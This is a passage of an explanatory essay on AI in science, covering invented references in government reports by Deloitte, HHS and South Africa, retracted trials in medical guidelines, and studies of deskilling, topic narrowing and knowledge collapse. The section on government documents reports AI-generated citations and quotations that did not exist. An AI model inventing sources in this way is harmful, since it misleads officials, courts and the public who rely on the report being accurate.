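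A person wrote this paper, and the doubts concern its data, so it is not evidence that AI produces false findings or fails to help materials scientists. It is a weaker example of unsafe uptake than Surgisphere, because people are known only to have praised it, covered it in the news and cited it. Acemoglu and Autor worried about its effect on "discussions and projections", but neither they nor MIT identified any decision that had depended on it.

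### Government documents with invented sources

Invented references are still rare in scientific papers, but they have turned up in several government documents, where they can support decisions about money and law. In December 2024 the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* dates the report to 4 July 2025. Deloitte's report cited academic papers that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found and reported the errors, according to Newsday (2025). Deloitte published a corrected version in October, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model, and repaid part of its A$440,000 fee.

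Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations, according to a Fortune (2025) article about similar problems in a Deloitte report for a Canadian province. That may be true, since a consultant can inspect an IT system properly and then use a chatbot to fill in the footnotes. But a reader who finds one invented source cannot tell which other parts of the report the consultant checked.

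A similar case occurred in May 2025, when the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released its "MAHA Report" on Americans' health, which cited studies that nobody could find. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that many people suspected AI, but it does not confirm that AI was used.

South Africa's case was even more awkward, because the document that cited invented sources was a draft national policy on AI. The Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. News24 then reported the invented sources, according to The Next Web. Scroll.in reports that at least six of the 67 entries in the bibliography were invented. The communications minister withdrew the draft before the end of April, though the law firm Fasken (2026) expected the policy's direction to stay much the same because it followed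 a 2024 framework. The public comment stage caught a problem that the department's own quality control and the Cabinet had both missed.

The most consequential case came two months later, on 23 June 2026, when HHS issued new rules for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress reserves three-quarters of this money for repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The new rules required grantees to promote abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body works when healthy. HHS cancelled most of the existing grants within 72 hours, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Overhaul of Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* by Public Citizen, which represented some of the organisations that sued.

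One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven articles HHS had cited and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of articles in different journals. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that one of the real articles was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, though HHS had cited it on how adolescents make decisions.

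On 19 August, in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), federal judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new rules while the case continued. He called the faulty references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he inferred this from the errors and made no finding that anyone at HHS had used AI. He declined to restore the cancelled grants because a different court might have to rule on them. The grants were worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant* (2026).

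The invented articles probably didn't persuade anyone at HHS. The department had tried to impose many of the same priorities in 2025, until another judge struck them down, and in its own notice it admitted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy. The references look more like support added after the decision was made. The judge in this case also found many other faults, such as vague terms and unexplained changes of policy. The case is good evidence that a department can issue binding rules without anyone looking up seven cited articles, but much weaker evidence that AI misled the people who wrote the rules.

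In the other government documents, too, people apparently chose the policies, and AI at most helped to write the justification. Nobody in these cases acted on a finding that an AI system had produced itself, such as the effect of a drug or the strength of a beam. The A-Lab's list of new compounds was partly such a finding, but the known harm was a misleading scientific record. Similar mistakes may well have happened in hospitals and engineering firms in 2026. They would be harder to discover, because outsiders can check the footnotes in a public document but not a firm's internal calculations.

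### How retracted trials get into medical guidelines

Doctors usually rely on guidelines rather than on a single trial. Guidelines are based on systematic reviews, which collect all the trials on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. This should protect patients from one bad paper, as long as someone removes it.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis. When they repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials, the estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%.

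In a review of drugs against nausea after surgery, granisetron seemed clearly better than droperidol across 19 trials. After Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and those showed no clear difference between the drugs.

The team then looked for guidelines that drew on the 68 most seriously affected reviews and found 157. Some of these may not have relied on the affected results. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery, for example, used the review of granisetron and droperidol but not the affected result. On the other hand, the team searched only for documents in English and missed guidelines that cited retracted trials directly.

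Some of the changes would also have happened if the team had removed sound trials, because a small meta-analysis can shift when it loses any of its data. The results suggest this, since removing trials with data problems changed the direction of 8.5% of meta-analyses and removing trials retracted for other reasons changed the direction of 8.0%. Removing randomly chosen sound trials for comparison would show how much of the effect came from bad data.

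Half of the retractions took more than 21 months, and a review published before a retraction could not have accounted for it. But 38.3% of the reviews came out after a journal had already retracted at least one of their trials. Some review authors had probably finished their searches before the retraction, while others could have found it in a database in minutes. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

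About a third of the trials date from 2010 or earlier, so most of this has little to do with generative AI. But a convincing AI-generated fake trial would enter reviews and guidelines the same way. At least 172 of the retracted trials came from paper mills. AI makes such papers much cheaper to produce, and the process of removing them from reviews and guidelines has not sped up to match.

### The failures nobody has found

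| Case | Time until retraction, correction or other public action | Who found the problem | What nobody had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgisphere | 13 days | Outside researchers | Inspect the hospital records |
| Toner-Rodgers | About 6 months | Acemoglu and Autor reported concerns to MIT | Confirm the data with the company |
| Deloitte in Australia | 3 months | A welfare-law researcher | Look up the references |
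| South Africa's AI policy | Under 3 weeks | Journalists | Look up the references |
| HHS grant rules | 8 weeks | A lawyer for the other side | Look up the references |

Most of the people who found these errors had a special reason to look. Rudge knew the subject of the Deloitte report, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. If a report had an obscure subject and no opponents, its errors could go unnoticed for years. Most of the errors in the table are invented references, because it is easy to prove that a reference doesn't exist. If an AI system had chosen the wrong statistical test for the same reports, the mistake might have done more harm and attracted no attention.

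A list of failures can't give a failure rate without the total number of uses. Suppose journalists expose five government reports with invented sources in a year. Those known failures would be 10% of the total if governments used AI on 50 reports, but only 0.01% if they used it on 50,000. Nobody publishes that total, so the growing number of known cases could reflect more careless use, more use of every kind, or more people checking footnotes.

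Early use that went well is even less visible. A doctor who follows a correct preprint three months before a journal publishes it may save lives, but no court or newspaper will investigate. Nobody has counted such cases to compare them with the failures, so case reports will always make waiting look better than it is.

### Acting now or waiting for a check

This example uses the Surgisphere dates to illustrate the consequences of waiting, but all its other numbers are invented. A paper reports that a drug is killing patients, and an independent check will take 12 days. The organisers of a trial can pause the trial at once or continue until the check is finished.

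Suppose 20 patients a day start taking the drug in the trial. If the paper is right, the drug will kill 5% of them. Enrolling patients for 12 more days would then cause 12 × 20 × 0.05 = 12 deaths.

Pausing delays the trial's result by 12 days. Suppose the paper is wrong, the drug has a one in ten chance of working, and doctors around the world could save 20 lives a day with it if it works. On average, 12 × 20 × 0.1 = 24 people would then die because of the delay.

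If *p* is the chance that the paper is right, carrying on costs 12*p* lives and pausing costs 24(1 − *p*).

| Chance that the paper is right | Expected deaths from carrying on | Expected deaths from pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 67% | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 21.6 |

Someone who trusted *The Lancet* on 22 May 2020 might have put the chance at 80%, and on these numbers should have paused the trial. Once Surgisphere had refused to share its data, even 10% would have been a high estimate, and the trial should have restarted. Randomised trials later found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients, so the actual pause probably led to few deaths, but nobody knew that in May.

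A faster check helps even people who act at once. If someone had demanded the hospital records and received an answer in two days, a pause at 80% confidence would have led to 0.8 expected deaths instead of 4.8.

The comparison also depends on whether people can undo what they did. The WHO could restart its trial within two weeks, but in the HHS case, a judge's order blocking the new rules would not necessarily bring back the cancelled grants. HHS had very little to gain by skipping the check, since looking up seven articles would have delayed its rules by an afternoon at most.

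## Evidence on whether scientists lose skill and understanding

Chris Rudge spotted the invented sources in Deloitte's report partly because he knew welfare law. If researchers who work with AI stop building up this kind of knowledge, fewer people will be able to catch similar errors.

Using AI could lead to three kinds of loss. Scientists may lose the ability to do some tasks without AI, or never learn to do them. A research community may have correct results that none of its members can explain. Scientists may also study a smaller range of questions, because AI works better on some than on others. Trials and hospital records provide evidence on skill, and publication data provide evidence on the range of questions. Work on shared understanding is mostly argument and theory.

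### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A common measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

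The 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before they had AI. After they had started using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. They had 28 years of experience on average, so the result seemed to show that even experts can lose a skill within months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system and paid less attention when it was off.

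But the clinics had also become much busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The suspension freed them to take patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), thinks the workload could explain the drop and doubts that such experienced doctors would lose a skill in three months. The patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but, as Zhou points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

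Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

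| | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while using AI. The gain that remained after they stopped using it disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination, so AI had not taught them anything lasting.

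Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team suggests the results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish drop may therefore have been a temporary habit. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Its less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which should have improved their skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

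*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the Polish result as an early signal from a single study, which seems right. The doctors' work is also very different from scientific research. A doctor looks for growths several times a day, while a chemist may design a new kind of experiment twice a year. All 19 Polish doctors had also learned their skill before AI arrived, unlike a student who starts with it.

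### People who learn with AI from the start

The best-known trial on learning, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some worked without AI, some used ordinary GPT-4, and some used a version that gave hints but not the answer.

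KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils using ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than pupils without AI, and those using an AI tutor solved 127% more. On a later test without AI, the pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

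The random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the harm. A carefully designed tutor avoided the harm and more than doubled success in practice sessions, but it did not raise test scores. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought the pupils were learning much more.

Universities also struggle to measure learning from coursework when students can use AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams where they could not. The gap doesn't prove that AI harmed their learning, because assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

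Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults in a situation closer to research. They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before, and gave a random half an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

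The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them to find errors. Researchers need the same skill to check what an AI system has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
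|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

The programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as those without AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway. The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because a user who hardly has to write a request also has less reason to think about the task.

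A biologist learning a new statistics package is in much the same position as these programmers. Doctoral training as a whole is very different because it takes years, nobody has the answers in advance, and a supervisor may notice what a student has failed to learn. Results from an hour with Trio therefore can't show what happens to a doctoral student by the fourth year.

A long trial with doctoral students would be hard to run because few of them are likely to obey a ban on AI for four years. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, which each took a single sitting, 35% and then about 25% of participants used AI after being told not to.

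### Whether scientists study fewer questions

Scientists with full command of their subject may still choose the questions that suit AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

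The researchers trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total. The researchers then used another model to place every paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew separate batches of papers that had and hadn't used AI, and measured how wide an area each batch covered.

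Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that did not. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers citing the same earlier study also cited each other 22% less often if that study had used AI. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds" around a few popular topics, where researchers may duplicate work without knowing it.

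Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

The 4.63% is the difference in topic coverage between papers that used AI and papers that did not, and the papers without AI made up more than 99% of the total. It does not measure how much science has shrunk, although Hao and colleagues come close to saying that it does in their abstract. Science as a whole would cover fewer topics only if AI drew people away from subjects that nobody else then took up.

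AI may not have caused the difference either. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers clustered in topics with plentiful data, almost regardless of a topic's popularity or funding. A geneticist with a huge data set may have adopted AI without changing topic. But the rewards for individuals who adopt AI give other scientists a reason to move to such topics. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI first, which could explain part of those rewards, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. They acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

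Most of the data also come from before chatbots. Older machine-learning methods needed large data sets, which led scientists to subjects that had them. A geologist with a dozen rock samples could do little with those methods but can discuss the samples with a chatbot. AI might therefore narrow science less in future, although the early figures for generative AI also show narrowing. Some overlap in what scientists study is also useful, because results become more reliable when several groups work on the same question.

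### Thinking that one understands

In their 2024 *Nature* article *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that scientists might not notice that they understand less. They argue that a scientist with an accurate AI prediction may wrongly believe they can explain what it predicts. A group that tests only the ideas AI can handle may believe it is considering every possibility. Researchers may also treat an AI system as neutral, although its answers reflect the data and choices of the people who built it.

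The papers in Hao's study fit the warning about untested ideas, but they can't show what the scientists believed. Shen and Tamkin's experiment offers some evidence against a complete illusion. Programmers who had used AI rated their own learning lower than the others rated theirs, so they seem to have noticed that they had missed something. A scientist who reads fluent explanations of a protein every day, but is never quizzed on them, may have less chance to notice.

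In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give a historical example of accurate predictions without understanding. Astronomers once believed that the planets and the Sun moved around the Earth. Whenever a planet strayed from its predicted path, they added another small circle, called an epicycle, to its orbit. The predictions became very accurate, so accuracy alone gave astronomers no reason to drop the theory. They eventually put the Sun at the centre because that explained the same movements much more simply. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will be good at making bad theories more accurate, as epicycles did, and that scientists who get accurate predictions from a bad theory will stop looking for a better one. However, an AI system could also look for a simpler theory if asked.

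A broader argument is that producing more papers can slow science down. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but several measures suggest that progress did not speed up to match. For example, scientists asked to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. One explanation is that nobody can read everything, so scientists keep citing well-known papers and overlook unusual ideas. On this view, using AI to write more papers would not speed up progress, because progress is limited by how much scientists can read.

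The measures of progress are weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit. For example, AlphaFold is not disruptive by the measure used to count "disruptive" papers. Fort and co-authors also found that US companies were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before, which conflicts with a general decline.

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because AI systems not only produced more papers but also settled problems that people had worked on for generations. They could reply that they define real progress as a breakthrough in understanding, and few people could claim to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Lean accepted it. Whether AI has sped up mathematics therefore depends partly on whether a theorem counts as progress before anyone can explain it.

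### How a society could lose knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI could help every person who uses it and still leave them all knowing less. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a puzzling case gains both kinds of knowledge. Learning about the case helps the patient, and other doctors also benefit from what the doctor learns about the disease.

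When an AI system gives the doctor good advice about the case, the doctor has less reason to study it, and the patient does just as well or better. But other doctors no longer get the general lesson that studying the case would have produced. No single doctor has a reason to worry about this, because each contributes so little to what doctors know collectively.

General knowledge also goes out of date, for instance when new diseases appear. If *X* is this year's stock of general knowledge and *E* is what people add to it, next year's stock, *X*′, is given by

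1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *w*,

where *w* measures how fast knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that *w* is 0.02, the stock is 10 and people add 2.5 a year. Then 1/12.5 + 0.02 is 0.1, so the stock stays at 10. If AI leads people to add only 1.25, next year's stock is about 9.2, and if they went on adding 1.25 it would settle at about 7.3.

In the model, doctors come to add less than 1.25, because those with less general knowledge get less out of studying a case and so study less. The stock of general knowledge then falls further, in the worst case to zero. At that point even excellent advice about a case is useless, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that such advice has no value to someone without general knowledge.

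This worst case requires people to respond extremely strongly to incentives. In the model, effort *e* has a cost of *e*^*α*/*α*, and general knowledge can disappear completely only if *α* is below about 1.25. If we ignore diminishing returns, an *α* that low means that halving the reward for studying would cut the amount people study to less than a sixteenth of what it was. Scientists are unlikely to react so strongly, because they get paid to study and often enjoy it. If people respond less, better AI still reduces the stock of general knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

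Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure how people respond, but they cite evidence that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, because people now ask AI instead. This fits the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that programmers know less.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. That may be reasonable for a system that gives investment advice, but AI-automated research produces new theorems and protein structures. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce general knowledge too, the stock of it no longer falls to zero. Their other main conclusions hold as long as AI can't fully replace human effort.

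Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and leaves before the next arrives. In a real laboratory, a professor of 65 works beside students of 25 and can insist that they do the hard work of learning. Robbins argues that including older people would change the model's main results on stability. Their presence would probably slow a decline, but it might not stop one if they also found it easier to ask the AI.

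MIT's Stone Center draws a drastic policy from the model: a temporary ban on AI that gives such personal advice, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy. That would give patients worse advice now to prevent a collapse that may never happen. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always makes them better off, so giving mathematicians more credit for explaining AI proofs to one another would help without making AI advice worse.

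### Whether understanding matters if the results are right

Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, said of the Polish study that one side would ask "who cares if more cancer is identified". Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Most patients would accept AI support for those results, even if radiologists got worse at working alone.

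Adding human judgement to AI can even produce worse results than using AI alone. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 74% on written cases without AI and 76% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Medicine has long used drugs that nobody could explain, such as lithium, because trials could test whether they worked. Understanding how a drug works becomes more useful outside the conditions of the trials. It helps a doctor guess whether the drug will harm a patient with a rare kidney disease, or whether a similar molecule might work better.

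Scientists also routinely rely on work they can't check. A biologist who uses a standard statistical test has probably never read the proof behind it, but some statistician has, and can explain what goes wrong if the data violate the test's assumptions. This kind of trust works because somebody understands each part. If nobody understands an AI result, scientists have no one to ask about it.

People might instead learn by asking the AI, but the results so far are modest. The Turkish pupils learned no more with the AI tutor than they did alone, and the Norwegian doctors kept no clear benefit after they lost access to the AI. Some of the programmers did learn well by asking the AI for explanations. Such explanations may be enough for a scientist who needs one fact about an unfamiliar subject, but they are a poor substitute for years of practice when the scientist has to judge the AI's answer.

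Tucker presents the other side of the argument, that an AI system without supervision could repeat the same mistake on a massive scale. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it scored only 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Routine use had not revealed how weak it was. But expertise does not fully protect against AI errors. In another study, doctors trained in AI were still misled by its wrong advice.

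The need for human expertise depends on what other checks exist. If every mathematician forgot how to prove theorems, the proof checker Lean would still reject an invalid proof, but biologists have no comparable tool for checking their findings.

### Who will judge later results

Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms build much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of doing research. The same probably applies to scientific fields. A doctoral student who spends a year on an experiment that fails may publish nothing, but will later recognise the same fault in someone else's paper. Similarly, in Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worries that pupils who lean on AI won't build the skills they need to use it well.

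Junior scientists may also get fewer chances to learn. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had 31% fewer junior members on average than other teams (1.99 compared with 2.89), but only 11% fewer established scientists. This gap is consistent with AI doing work that used to go to beginners, though some kinds of AI research may need fewer people. The total number of junior scientists trained may also have fallen by less than 31%, because there may have been more teams. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by Ide in which firms that automate entry-level tasks slow their own long-term growth, because novices no longer pick up tacit knowledge from experts.

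Such a loss would take a long time to show. Suppose a field has 100 experts, 5% of them retire each year, and five newly trained people replace them. If the field starts training only three a year, it will still have 84 experts after ten years and 74 after twenty. About 60 of the 84 experts at ten years will have trained before the change, so referees' reports could look as good as ever for a decade while the students who would later take over refereeing were learning much less.
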